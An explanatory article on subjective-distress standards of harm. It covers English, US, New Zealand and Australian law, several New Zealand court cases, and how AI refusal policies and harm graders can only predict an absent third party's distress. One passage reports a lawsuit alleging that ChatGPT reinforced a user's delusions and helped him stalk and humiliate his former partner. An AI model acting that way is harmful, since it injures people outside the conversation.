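# Subjective-distress standards of harm in law, content moderation and AI evaluation

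## What a distress standard asks, and what an AI system can see

A distress standard is a rule under which harm depends, wholly or partly, on the affected person's emotional suffering. The affected person is the one whom a message, image or act is about or aimed at. Such rules appear in criminal statutes, civil law and the policies of online platforms. For instance, New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015* defines harm as "serious emotional distress". Many laws on harmful speech do not use a distress standard. Defamation law, for example, concerns the claimant's reputation among other people.

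A distress standard is attractive because much of the harm from cruel words is in how a particular person feels, and the same words can hurt one person and amuse another. A list of banned words would catch affectionate insults between old friends and miss a polite sentence that the sender knows will devastate the recipient. But applying a distress standard requires finding out what the affected person felt, or guessing what they will feel. A court can hear witnesses, but a chatbot asked to write the message has to respond before anyone has read it.

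Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a song mocking a named colleague's divorce, to play at the staff party. The request contains no threat, and the whole office may already know about the divorce. People write rude songs for each other's birthdays and leaving parties, and some of the people mocked are delighted, but this song could cause the colleague severe distress.

### Four questions

Drafters of a distress standard must decide whose feelings count, whether distress must occur or only be likely, how severe it must be, and who judges. English law has two related offences that differ mainly in whether someone must actually be distressed.

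Section 4A of the *Public Order Act 1986* covers a person who uses threatening, abusive or insulting words or behaviour, intending to cause someone harassment, alarm or distress, and does cause it to "that or another person". Someone must have suffered one of these, but it need not be the intended target. If the colleague laughed at the song but another guest, who had divorced that month, left in tears, the guest's distress could count. The prosecutor would still have to prove the intention and that the lyrics were threatening, abusive or insulting.

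Section 5 of the same Act requires only that someone within hearing or sight was likely to suffer harassment, alarm or distress, not that anyone did. The offence is narrower than section 4A in other respects. Merely insulting words do not qualify, and the accused has a defence if they had no reason to believe that such a person was within hearing or sight. The maximum penalty is a fine, whereas section 4A allows six months in prison.

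The US federal stalking statute (govinfo, *Stalking*) covers conduct that causes the target substantial emotional distress, is an attempt to cause it, or could reasonably be expected to cause it. Distress to the target's immediate family, spouse or partner also counts. Among other requirements, the offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to keep watch on them for one of those purposes.

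"Substantial" in that clause sets a severity threshold, and distress below it does not trigger the rule. New Zealand uses "serious", while the English offences put no adjective before "distress". None of these words has a unit of measurement, so judges have to decide what they mean.

Most tests consider what the person actually felt (the subjective element), what an ordinary reasonable person would feel or conclude (the objective element), or both. Under a purely subjective rule, a speaker can be penalized because a listener is unusually sensitive or exaggerates. A purely objective rule can lead to the conviction of someone whose supposed victim did not mind, and can leave a person unprotected if their distress was real but uncommon. Some legislatures therefore require both elements.

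Likelihood is separate from the objective element, though the two are easily confused. "This colleague, who cried at work last month, will probably be distressed" is a forecast about an actual person, and it requires facts about that colleague. "An ordinary person in the middle of a divorce would be distressed" is a judgement about an imagined person. It requires far fewer facts, so anybody who has to decide without meeting the affected person is tempted to rely on it.

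The speaker's intention is also a separate matter, because it is a fact about the speaker, and a decision-maker who establishes it learns only a little about the effect. The user may want to humiliate the colleague but make them laugh, or may mean the song as a gesture of solidarity but upset them badly. Section 4A and the American statute both require some kind of intention in addition to their rules about distress.

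### What anyone can know, and when

The song doesn't exist when the user requests it, so the chatbot can't observe a reaction to it. A human songwriter couldn't either, but could call a mutual friend. The chatbot can ask the user, but the answer will be the user's own account.

Now suppose someone films the performance and uploads it. The platform has the video, the account that posted it and the comments. It may also have a complaint from the colleague. Under its rules, Meta removes some kinds of harassing content only if the person concerned reports it. A complaint is decent evidence that somebody objects, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nobody objects, because the colleague may not know the video exists.

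If the matter reaches a court or an employment tribunal, the colleague can testify, guests can describe the colleague's face, and lawyers can put the user's messages in evidence and cross-examine the witnesses. None of this shows directly what the colleague felt, and the colleague's testimony comes late and from someone with a stake in the result. But the evidence concerns the person whose distress is at issue, and it comes after the event, when the colleague has already reacted.

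Therefore, no one can apply a requirement of actual distress at the point of generation, however capable the model is. They can only apply a standard based on predicted distress, and the quality of that prediction depends on the facts used to make it.

Research on teasing suggests which facts those are. The review *Just kidding* describes playful teasing as highly ambiguous and probably dependent on each party's guesses about what is in the other's mind. *That's Not Funny* asked people who had been teased how they worked out what the teaser meant. Their answers fell into four groups: background knowledge, context, tone and other features of the voice, and something in themselves. Background knowledge mattered most to how they responded. A typed request for lyrics has no tone of voice and includes only the background the user provides.

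The user's assurance that it is all in fun is better evidence of what the user intends than of how the colleague will take it, and the user will overestimate how much it shows. For *Intentions in Teasing*, Kruger, Gordon and Kuban (2006) recruited 35 pairs of college roommates. One member of each pair recalled a real occasion of teasing the other, and both then privately rated it on 11-point scales for how humorous, mean, light-hearted, hurtful and annoying it was. On the combined score, where higher means kinder, teasers averaged 7.77 and targets 6.82. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.55, so teasers had a fair idea of how their targets felt, but they rated the teasing as kinder than the targets did. The gap is moderate, and it comes from volunteers who lived together and were willing to discuss the episode, so it is a poor guide to how far apart two colleagues might be on the subject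 of a divorce. Kruger and colleagues argue that targets often miss the benign intention, and give it less weight when they do notice it.

Rank probably matters too. *You Must Be Joking!* argues on theoretical grounds that a difference in power leads the teller and the listener to set different limits on what is acceptable in a joke. In *Harmony and Distress*, an interview study of South Korean workplaces, 29 participants, most of them in junior positions, described negative emotions provoked by humour. Such interviews cannot show how often jokes hurt junior staff, but they give a reason to find out whether the song comes from the colleague's manager or from a friend at the next desk.

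For each fact relevant to the song, the table shows what information the model has when the request arrives and what a tribunal might have later.

| Fact | The model, at the request | A tribunal, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The lyrics | The full text, since the model writes it | The full text, perhaps a recording |
| Whether the colleague agreed to the song or asked for it | The user's word, if the user mentions it | The colleague's testimony |
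| How the colleague feels about the divorce | The user's impression at most | Testimony, messages, friends |
| Rank and history between the two | Whatever the request happens to reveal | Witnesses, employment records |
| Delivery and audience | A plan | Guests' accounts, video |
| What the user wants to achieve | The wording and any stated purpose | Messages, cross-examination |
| How the colleague reacted | Nothing, because it has not happened | Testimony from the colleague and others |

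The lyrics are the only part of the case that the model can assess as well as the tribunal can, and they are unlikely to settle the matter. Most people would see no harm in the song if the colleague commissioned it to get the subject over with, but hardly anyone would defend it if the colleague had begged the office never to mention the divorce. The user could type exactly the same request in both cases.

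### The user and the absent colleague

AI companies do a good deal of work on distress, but nearly all of what they publish concerns a different person, the user. The model has the text that a user in trouble types, sometimes for hours. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company called such conversations "difficult to detect and measure" because they are so rare, and accepted some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

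OpenAI has since widened the evidence its models can use. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, model-written notes on earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can draw on in a later conversation. On long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The company is confident enough in its detection to act on it outside the chat. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how automated systems and trained reviewers can prompt an alert to a friend or relative whom the user has nominated. OpenAI's work also covers harm to others, but there the signals indicate what the user intends, not the other person's state of mind.

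*Lost in Delusion* (2026) measures even the user's distress only from what the user discloses. Its grading instructions tell a model to read the whole dialogue, rate the severity of the user's "self-disclosed" distress, and state whether its confidence is high or low. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to recover the level of user distress that two small open models represented at each turn. As that estimate rose, the models did less explaining and teaching. Star and colleagues say that the probe measures the model's own estimate and should not be judged by whether it agrees with human judgements of distress.

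There is nothing comparable to probe or rate for the colleague, who has told the chatbot nothing. Any information the chatbot has about the colleague came from the user, who wants the song.

A lawsuit in California shows the same structure with far higher stakes. An anonymous plaintiff alleges that her former partner used GPT-4o intensively for months, and that it reinforced his delusions and helped him stalk and humiliate her, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. She was not part of those conversations. She says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, and that the company acknowledged it as "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. By her account, her own description of what was happening to her reached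 OpenAI only from outside the chat.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) separates emotional harm to users from harm to third parties who, like her, never use the system. It argues that existing safety frameworks cover emotional harm narrowly or not at all. The third-party harm it describes is mostly indirect, as when a flattering chatbot leaves its user surer of being right and less willing to make peace with other people. The song is a more direct case, because the model's output itself causes the hurt.

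### Refusal policies, graders and ground truth

A refusal policy is the written rules and training that determine which requests an AI model declines. OpenAI publishes much of its own in the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an early-2025 version, said that one section was meant to cover every reason for a refusal. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that these include minimising harm, with attention to "foreseeable consequences", and care for the circumstances of those affected. Anthropic's guidance for its model Claude, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), lists the probability that an action leads to harm at all, given the plausible reasons behind a request, and the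 severity of that harm. Both companies' rules rely on prediction, because the model must decide whether to refuse when it generates its response, and neither makes refusal depend on what the colleague actually feels.

A harm grader is a model or scoring procedure that labels prompts or outputs as harmful. Developers use graders to test models before release and to filter live traffic. Most evaluate text. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) sorted the categories of several such systems by what they judge, and it put the listed categories of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, under the model's output. It did the same with the toxicity score of Perspective API, a Google tool for rating comments. That score does refer to a reaction, since it defines a toxic comment as one "likely to make people leave a discussion". But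 "people" here means participants in general, while the colleague at the party is one particular person who may have no easy way to leave.

To build or check a grader, developers need examples labelled with the right answers, called the ground truth or gold standard. These answers usually come from annotators, whom a company or laboratory pays or recruits to label content that in most cases does not concern them. This is sensible for some tasks. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accept that detecting toxic language can benefit from a range of outside perceptions, but they object to treating outsiders' labels as a record of someone's private state, such as an emotion. They asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, took those labels as the gold standard, and found that labels from both human outsiders and language models showed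 poor to fair agreement with them.

Those outsiders at least had something that the person in question had written. An annotator who marks the divorce song has only the lyrics, which the model wrote from the user's idea. The annotator can soundly judge whether the lyrics are cruel, but whether the colleague would be distressed depends on the other rows of the table. A grader could agree with its annotators on every song in a test set and still be wrong about whether the colleagues would be distressed, and its accuracy score would not show the error.

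## New Zealand cases in which distress must be proved

Under New Zealand's *Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015*, judges must decide whether a message caused a particular person serious emotional distress. In their rulings, they explain which kinds of evidence persuaded them and which did not.

### The offence and the civil route

The New Zealand Parliament wrote three elements into the offence in section 22. The prosecution must prove all of them beyond reasonable doubt:

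1. The defendant posted a digital communication intending it to cause harm to the victim, meaning the person it targeted.
2. The post would cause harm to an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position.
3. The post did cause harm to the victim.

Posting includes sending, so a private text message is enough. The message need not be false. The maximum penalty for an individual is two years in prison or a fine of NZ$50,000.

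The test therefore has an objective element and a subjective one. Suppose someone filmed the song about the colleague's divorce and posted it to humiliate the colleague. However cruel the lyrics, the poster would commit an offence only if the video would have seriously distressed an ordinary person in the middle of a divorce and did seriously distress the colleague.

A court deciding whether a post "would cause harm" may consider how extreme the language is, the victim's age and characteristics, whether the sender was anonymous, whether the post was repeated, how far it spread, whether it was true, and its context, along with any other factors it chooses. Most of the listed factors are facts about the message and its circulation, which a stranger could establish without meeting the victim.

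The civil route is less demanding, because the applicant doesn't have to prove that the sender meant to hurt anyone, and a prediction of distress can be enough. Someone who says that a digital communication has harmed them, or will, can apply to the District Court once Netsafe, the online-safety organisation that handles complaints under the Act, has had a chance to deal with the complaint. Under section 12, the judge must find a serious, repeated or threatened serious breach of at least one of ten "communication principles", and must find that the breach has caused harm or is likely to. The principles prohibit threats, harassment, false allegations and the disclosure of sensitive personal facts, among other things.

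Section 19 allows the judge to order the sender to take material down, stop the conduct, publish a correction or apologise. The judge must first weigh eleven matters, including the level of harm, the sender's purpose, the affected person's vulnerability, the public interest and how both sides behaved. The judge may decide on written material alone and accept evidence that other courts would exclude. Section 18 permits interim orders, which judges sometimes make before the sender has had a chance to reply.

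### Police v B

The first judgment to interpret section 22 came in November 2016. David Harvey, a retired judge, followed the case through its three rulings in *Case Note* (2017). A couple had separated in May 2015, and the wife had obtained a protection order. The husband could track her phone and had access to her cloud storage. When she began dating that August, he let her and her date know that he knew where they had been. He then asked her to cancel the order and threatened to post photographs of her online if she did not stop seeing other men.

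Later that month a friend of hers saw a Facebook page under a name very similar to hers. It had photographs of her partly undressed and links to pornographic sites. She had taken the pictures herself after the separation and did not know how he had got them. He admitted to the police that he had created the page. Parliament did not create a separate offence for intimate recordings, which depends on consent, until 2022, so the prosecution had to prove distress.

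After hearing the prosecution's evidence, Judge Colin Doherty considered whether there was a case to answer. He found that the threat was sufficient evidence of intent. He also found, by a narrow margin, that the page would cause serious distress to an ordinary reasonable person in the woman's position, as an estranged wife whose husband was trying to control her.

Judge Doherty dismissed the charge because he was not satisfied that the complainant had suffered the distress the law required. She was frustrated, anxious, angry and very upset, and had thought about taking time off work but did not recall doing so. The New Zealand Law Society's *Cyber law two years on not without controversy* also reports evidence that she became "very depressed", was "almost crying" and needed someone with her for support. The judge noted that nobody had clinically diagnosed depression. The public broadcaster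 RNZ (2017) quoted his ruling that "being merely upset or annoyed" was not enough for the criminal law. He wanted either more detail from her about her reactions, her physical symptoms and how long they lasted, or an expert witness.

The lack of a diagnosis can't have been decisive by itself, because he had accepted that serious distress need not amount to a psychiatric disorder. The main problem seems to have been how brief the descriptions were.

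The police appealed, and in March 2017 Justice Mathew Downs allowed the appeal. Gibson (2017), in *Harmful Digital Communications Act case appealed in High Court*, quotes the testimony he relied on. The woman said that she had been "very upset for a long time" and that "medically I felt unfit to work for a few days". Justice Downs held that Judge Doherty was wrong to consider each description separately instead of "assessing the evidence in its totality", and that he had apparently disregarded context. The woman was already scared and anxious because of her husband's threat when she found the page.

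Harvey explains that Justice Downs treated whether distress is serious as partly a question of fact and partly a value judgement. A court should consider its intensity, duration, manifestation and context. The context includes whether a reasonable person in the complainant's position would have suffered serious distress. Justice Downs declined to supply synonyms for the statutory phrase, and he warned that in "the age of hyperbole" a witness who says "shock" or "depressed" may not be using the word in its medical sense. But the defence had left much of the complainant's account unchallenged, and taken as a whole it could support a finding of serious distress.

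The case went back to Judge Doherty, who decided it on 24 May 2017. The defence called no evidence. This time he considered the descriptions together, and accepted that the woman had suffered anger, frustration, anxiety and a degree of emotional distress. He found little or no evidence of how intense these reactions were or how long they lasted. Because he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that the distress was serious, he dismissed the charge again.

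The outcome is compatible with the High Court's ruling, because a judge need not convict on evidence that could support a conviction. But "for a long time" and "a few days" are some evidence of duration, and another judge might have convicted on the same transcript. The result might also have changed if the woman had described the same weeks more fully, even though her feelings would have been the same.

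### Later criminal cases

In September 2018, a defendant was convicted for posting abusive and derogatory material on several websites about a woman who had slept with the defendant's former partner. According to the District Court of New Zealand's summary (2018), the judge found serious distress based on the victim's impact statement, in which she said she had wanted to die after reading the posts.

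In December 2020 the same court discharged a man who had sent his former partner a series of sinister texts about death and killing, including a threat to burn down her mother's house. According to the District Court of New Zealand (2021), the texts made her angry and aggravated but did not cause her serious emotional distress. The judge told the man he had been lucky and would go to jail if he carried on and came back on a properly laid charge. Almost anyone shown only those texts would have wrongly predicted that they caused her serious distress.

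Neal (2023), in *Prosecution fails to prove who sent 'threatening' messages from joint Facebook account*, reports on an April 2023 trial in Nelson over posts about a court official. Posts attacking his credibility left him shocked and annoyed. After a later post showed a garage door near his home, with a caption about a drive-by, he said his anxiety "went through the roof" and he feared for his young family. Judge Pippa Sinclair held that the initial post had only "nudged at the definition of harm" but that the garage door post met it. She dismissed the charge because two people held the account and the prosecution could not prove which of them wrote the post.

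### Civil applications

In *Jones v Online Content Hosts* (2019), Jones had received six months of messages demanding intimate contact. Some came with pornography, and some threatened to release intimate pictures of her. When she blocked the sender, the messages resumed from other numbers and addresses. Judge Rowe had no doubt that the messages breached the communication principles, but thought it "less obvious" that they had caused harm or were likely to. Jones had said that she was stressed and could not concentrate on her work. The judge gave her five weeks to file more evidence. He also wanted to know whether the sender could carry out the threats, because he thought harm unlikely if they were empty. That reasoning is questionable, since a threat frightens anyone who believes it, whether or not the sender can act on it.

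Two years later, in *Sykes v North* (June 2021), Judge Rowe had much stronger evidence. The court replaced the names in both cases. Someone using fake accounts had sent Sykes messages urging her to kill herself, threatening to make her do it by force, and telling her she did not belong in the country. She believed the sender was North, her former partner. She described herself as depressed and suicidal, had sought medical help, and was taking prescribed medication. Judge Rowe considered both her account and how an ordinary person would react. He found that a reasonable person in her position would suffer serious distress, and called her own evidence of it "completely understandable". He ordered North to stop for the time being.

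North filed a notice of opposition, but neither she nor her lawyer appeared at the next hearing. In *Sykes v North* (2021), Judge Harvey accepted the same evidence and made the orders final. Sykes had supplied an affidavit and screenshots. Nobody cross-examined her, and neither judge mentions a doctor's report.

Of the successful claims, the father's in *Ives v Ives* (2023) had the weakest evidence of distress. His daughter had emailed his employer, accusing him of raping her years before and saying that she was pursuing criminal charges and would go to the news media. He denied the accusation, called the constant emails and messages incredibly stressful, and mentioned a health scare. Judge Kelly acknowledged that he had given no evidence of the level of his stress, but was satisfied that the message was "more than trivial, upsetting or annoying", particularly given the relationship. Judge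 Doherty uses similar words to describe how severe distress must be, but Judge Kelly applied them to the message, and so inferred the severity of the father's distress from what it said and from the fact that his daughter had written it.

The judge refused to make final orders without hearing from the daughter, but made an interim order barring her from posting or sending any digital communication about her father. The truth of her accusation was a matter for the police. The order therefore stopped a woman who said she was the victim of a serious crime from writing about her father online, although there was little evidence of how distressed he was.

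Jones's evidence was about as good as the father's. The difference is partly procedural, since the father sought an urgent order against a known person, while Jones wanted internet companies to identify a stranger. Even so, Judge Rowe asked for more evidence of distress, whereas Judge Kelly was willing to infer it.

The evidence was much fuller in *Tucker v Pere*, which reached the High Court in 2024. Samuel Tucker had worked at a dog daycare business run by Nicola Pere, and his Facebook posts alleged cruelty to animals there. He did not name her, but she was the public face of the business, and some of the hundreds of comments threatened her with violence. The NZ Herald's *High Court case has two big lessons for small business owners* describes her affidavit, in which she reported anxiety, sleeplessness and panic attacks so severe that she had trouble breathing. She had received medical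 advice and medication, had taken herself and the business off social media, and was terrified to drive the company's marked vehicle. Justice Jane Anderson accepted that her level of fear was justified, partly because some of the people posting evidently knew where she lived.

According to the law firm Simpson Grierson, the High Court found that the distress threshold was met and upheld the orders against Tucker, although it called the case "not clear cut" and recognised his good intentions. A company cannot suffer emotional distress, so it mattered that readers would take an attack on the business as an attack on Pere.

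A judge may reject a claim of distress after hearing from the other side. In July 2024 the journalist Portia Mao discovered that a judge had ordered her to take down criticisms of Morgan Xiao, a former local-body candidate, and to apologise. Nobody had told her about the application, in which Xiao had said that her words badly hurt his dignity and that he "suffered mental pressure". About a year later Judge Richard McIlraith discharged the order. Price (2026), in *The Harmful Harmful Digital Communications Act?*, quotes the judge's finding that Xiao was a "regular and robust commentator", whose online reaction to the first ruling suggested that he had not moderated his tone. There was no independent evidence of distress, and the judge did not accept that Xiao had suffered it. Price reports that another interim takedown order, against Martyn Bradbury, was due for a contested hearing in early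 December 2026.

Strong evidence of distress does not help an applicant who cannot show a breach of the principles. In *Keller v Peters* (2025), a senior figure in a community organisation tried to stop a journalist, Ms Ridout, from publishing an article about women's complaints against him. He filed psychiatric evidence that publication would cause him significant emotional and psychological harm. Simpson Grierson's *High Court reset* explains that the District Court first restrained her, then lifted the order after hearing from her, and that the High Court dismissed his appeal because he had not shown a likely serious breach. The Court of Appeal took the same approach in 2026 when a man objected to newspaper reports of his conviction in China. Simpson Grierson's *Court of Appeal rejects HDCA as a back door to defamation claims* notes that he got no remedy despite the harm he and his family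 had experienced.

| Case | Stage | Evidence of distress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Police v B* (2016–17) | Criminal trial | Anger, anxiety, "very upset", unfit for work for a few days | Charge dismissed twice |
| Texts about killing (2020) | Criminal, no case to answer | Anger and aggravation | Defendant discharged |
| *Jones* (2019) | Civil, first review | Stress, poor concentration at work | Judge asked for more evidence |
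| *Sykes* (2021) | Civil, final | Depression, suicidal thoughts, medication | Orders to stop |
| *Ives* (2023) | Civil, interim, one side heard | "Incredibly stressful" messages, health scare | Interim order to stop |
| *Tucker v Pere* (2024) | Civil, appeal | Panic attacks, sleeplessness, medication, changed habits | Orders upheld |
| *Xiao v Mao* (2025) | Civil, both sides heard | "Mental pressure", nothing independent | Interim order discharged |
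| *Keller v Peters* (2025) | Civil, before publication | Psychiatric evidence of likely harm | No order against the journalist |

### How judges infer distress

The judges started from what the affected person said and looked for supporting signs, such as medical treatment or a change in habits. They read the message in light of the parties' history, then considered whether an ordinary person in the same position would have reacted the same way. Medical evidence helped, but judges did not require it. For example, Judge Sinclair accepted the court official's fear for his family as serious distress, and the trial report mentions no medical evidence.

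A complainant's own conduct can count against a claim as well as for it, as Xiao found. Harvey had warned in 2017 against the idea that people who are abusive online forfeit the right to complain. Someone who insults others and is not easily hurt can still suffer serious distress under sustained abuse. Past behaviour is reasonable evidence of how a person probably took an ordinary insult, but much weaker evidence of how they took anything worse.

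Checking a victim's distress against an ordinary person's reaction is harder to justify in a criminal case. The prosecution must already prove that the post would seriously distress a reasonable person in the victim's position. If a judge then uses that conclusion to help prove that this victim was seriously distressed, as Justice Downs appeared to allow, the requirement of actual harm becomes much weaker. Harvey objected that a finding of likely harm could lead automatically to a finding of actual harm, even though the victim might have felt robust that day and dismissed the post. He accepted that the surrounding facts bear on both questions, but wanted courts to answer them separately.

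New Zealand's Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, predicted in a 2012 passage quoted by Harvey that distress would usually be "sufficiently demonstrated by the nature of the communication itself". *Ives* comes close to that approach, while the discharge over the texts about killing shows how it can fail. The check is least harmful when it corroborates testimony, as in *Sykes*. When a judge uses it in place of testimony, a standard that was supposed to depend on the affected person's feelings becomes a judgement about the text and the relationship.

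Judges also seem to have become stricter about evidence. In *Severe distress must be proven for the law against harmful communications*, Harvey (2025) writes that courts are "demanding real proof of serious harm", citing the Mao case and another failed application by Xiao, against a journalist who had reposted a story and emailed him questions. Both cases concerned political reporting, where judges had strong reasons to protect speech, so they are weak evidence of what a court would require of someone like Jones.

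### Which disputes reach a judgment

The reported cases are a small and unusual sample of distressing messages. According to the New Zealand Law Society, prosecutors had filed more than 89 charges and courts had jailed seven people by the end of 2016. Yet *Police v B*, decided in November 2016, was the first case in which a judge analysed section 22, so we can't learn from most of the early charges how anyone assessed distress. Price, who follows the case law closely, says that almost all the cases since have been criminal rather than civil.

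Many people who are badly hurt never obtain a judgment. The affected person has to learn of the message, complain, and be willing to describe their feelings to officials and perhaps to the person who caused them. RNZ (2025) reported that a charge over more than 300 allegedly abusive emails failed in September 2025 because the complainant did not wish to give evidence. Netsafe may also resolve a complaint or decline to pursue it, in which case no judge considers the distress. Nobody can work out from the judgments how often a given kind of message causes serious distress, because they omit both the people who laughed it off and those who suffered without complaining.

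Even the published cases are incomplete. The court removed the messages from the *Sykes* judgment to protect the victim, so the judgment describes what she suffered but omits the words that caused it. Readers can learn from the case what evidence a judge accepts, but very little about which words cause distress.

In most of these cases, too, the judge was assessing a reaction that had already happened. *Keller v Peters* is the main exception, since the article had not been published and any distress from it could only be predicted. The courts had psychiatric evidence about a known man and could hear from the journalist about her reporting. They decided the case on the ground that no breach was likely, so they never had to rule on whether the prediction was right.

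## Tests that ask what an ordinary reasonable person would conclude

Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* lets a regulator order a platform to remove abuse of an adult. The regulator must decide what an "ordinary reasonable person" would conclude about the post, but doesn't need proof that the adult felt distress. Under New Zealand's criminal offence, by contrast, a prosecutor must prove that a post seriously distressed the person it targeted.

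Courts have long judged conduct by what an ordinary reasonable person would do. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English landowner whose hay rick caught fire and destroyed a neighbour's cottages argued that he had acted honestly on his own best judgement. The judges held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence, because individual judgement was "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". This standard is the same for everybody, and a court can apply it without finding out what anyone was thinking.

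The ordinary reasonable person judges different things under different laws. In a defamation case, the court considers what that person would take the article to mean. Under the Australian scheme, the person must also judge what the author was trying to do. A case about a post on X was decided on that difference.

### Section 7 of the Online Safety Act

An Australian adult who believes they are the target of online abuse can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online-safety regulator. The Commissioner may then give the platform a removal notice if the post meets the definition of "cyber-abuse material targeted at an Australian adult" in section 7. The material must be on a social media platform or another service that the Act covers, and it must satisfy two limbs:

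1. **Intention.** An ordinary reasonable person would conclude that the material was likely intended to have an effect of causing serious harm to a particular Australian adult.
2. **Offence.** An ordinary reasonable person in that adult's position would regard the material as menacing, harassing or offensive in all the circumstances.

Serious harm can be physical or mental, and it need not be permanent. Harm to mental health includes serious psychological harm and serious distress. The Act excludes "mere ordinary emotional reactions", such as distress, grief, fear and anger. Only the word "serious" therefore separates distress that counts as harm from distress that does not.

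This test depends on whether the poster appears to have intended to distress the adult. A post can therefore qualify even if its target was unmoved, and one that devastated its target stays up if an ordinary reasonable person would not conclude that the poster meant it to.

### The post about Teddy Cook

In July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which reconsiders government decisions afresh, interpreted these words at length in *X Corp and Elston v eSafety Commissioner*. In *Decision and Reasons for Decision*, Deputy President O'Donovan (2025) set aside a removal notice that the regulator had given X.

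The dispute began in February 2024 with a Daily Mail article about a World Health Organization panel on transgender health. The article was mostly about one member, Teddy Cook, an Australian transgender man. Christopher Elston, a Canadian who campaigns against gender transition for children, linked to the article on X. He called Cook a woman, adding "yes, she's female", and wrote that "people who belong in psychiatric wards" were writing the guidelines for others who belonged there.

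Cook complained to the regulator the next day about the article and several posts. Staff told him most of the material did not meet the legal criteria. They informally asked X to look at Elston's post, and X replied that the post did not break its rules. On 22 March an official issued the notice. X blocked the post in Australia, and both X Corp and Elston applied for review.

The official had reasoned largely from the wording. Elston had deliberately called Cook a woman, probably to mock and invalidate his gender identity. He had put "trans people" in quotation marks, which suggested the identity was false, and his remark about psychiatric wards was degrading. He had about 395,000 followers, so he probably understood how widely the post would spread and how much harm it would do. The official concluded that an ordinary reasonable person would think he had likely intended serious harm, including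 serious distress. On the separate question of whether the post was offensive, the official found that it fell below accepted standards of decency and used Cook "to personify the poster's contempt for transgender identity".

### What the ordinary person may know

Section 7 does not specify what information the ordinary reasonable person has, and the parties gave three answers.

The Commissioner drew on defamation law to argue that the ordinary person reads the post fairly quickly, along with the linked article and Elston's profile, and knows roughly how X works. Elston's later explanation would then be irrelevant, and the decision-maker might even have to ignore Cook's complaint. X Corp wanted the test to include the immediate context at the time of the post, such as the fact that Elston and Cook were strangers, but nothing that happened afterwards. Elston's lawyers argued that the test should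 take in all relevant evidence, whenever it came to light.

O'Donovan agreed with Elston's lawyers. The ordinary person in section 7 has to work out what the poster probably intended, which differs from forming an impression of an article. Parliament had also given the Commissioner power to demand documents and examine people under oath, and those powers would be of little use if the decision-maker had to ignore the results. The Commissioner may act quickly based on the post alone when the matter is urgent, but anyone who reviews the decision later should use any evidence that has emerged since.

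X Corp's lawyers gave a good example of why the text alone is not enough. "I'll see you in Melbourne tonight, darling" looks affectionate, but it is frightening if the writer is a domestic abuser and the recipient is hiding in Melbourne. Context can therefore also work against a speaker, although it helped the speaker in this case.

The tribunal's reading of "likely" made the intention limb harder to satisfy. The Commissioner argued that a real chance of harmful intent was enough. O'Donovan held that the ordinary person must think such intent more probable than not, because finding that someone set out to injure another person is serious and affects freedom of expression. Parliament had also meant the adult scheme to be stricter than the one for children.

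The decision-maker has to find only that an ordinary person with all the evidence would attribute the intention to the poster. The decision-maker does not need proof of what the poster actually intended. The poster's own account is relevant but cannot settle the matter.

O'Donovan then explained that serious distress need not be a psychiatric illness. He drew on the evidence of Gurvinder Kalra, a psychiatrist called by the Commissioner, who described its signs as a significant decline in someone's self-care, study, work or relationships, or thoughts of self-harm or suicide. O'Donovan added that if there are no such thoughts, the decline should persist for some time. New Zealand judges look for similar signs in the complainant. In Australia, the question is whether the poster seems to have wanted to cause distress this serious, and few people who write a cruel post have anything so specific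 in mind.

### Why the notice failed

The tribunal easily found that the offence limb was met, because a transgender man would be offended to be called a woman and described as a suitable patient for a psychiatric ward.

O'Donovan accepted that the post, read in isolation, looked like an attempt to wound Cook and might have entitled a reader to find that Elston probably intended serious harm. The wider evidence persuaded him otherwise. Elston had never heard of Cook before he read the article. He refers to all transgender people by their sex at birth, so doing so here was no sign of particular malice towards Cook. The post did not name Cook, and the only account it tagged was the World Health Organization's. It was a single post about information that the Daily Mail had already published, and there was no sign that Elston wanted his followers to attack Cook in large numbers.

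Elston denied any wish to cause harm. The tribunal believed him, though it rejected his attempt to soften what he had written about psychiatric wards. O'Donovan was certain that Elston did not care whether the post hurt Cook, but he held that this indifference did not amount to intention.

Material therefore cannot be removed merely because someone finds it seriously distressing. O'Donovan wrote that without the intention requirement, section 7 would be a "censorship tool based on emotional responses to posted material". The Commissioner did not have to prove that Cook had suffered, and such proof would often add little, because an unexpected reaction is poor evidence of what the poster intended.

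There was almost no evidence of Cook's feelings. In his complaint, he described his family and friends as "really distressed" but did not say how he felt himself, and no psychiatrist gave an opinion about him. That gap would probably have defeated a New Zealand prosecution, but it hardly mattered in this case.

The psychiatrists disagreed about how a transgender person might react to such a post. Andrew Amos, whose report Elston filed, thought a single post was unlikely to cause serious distress unless its content was extreme. Kalra thought this one was likely to cause serious distress or injury to a member of the panel because it attacked their work as an expert. Yet he also described the interaction of stress and resilience as unique to each individual and "unpredictable at best". O'Donovan could not draw a firm conclusion from either of them. If two specialists who know the person's situation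 and the exact words can disagree this much, there is reason to doubt a confident prediction based on the words alone.

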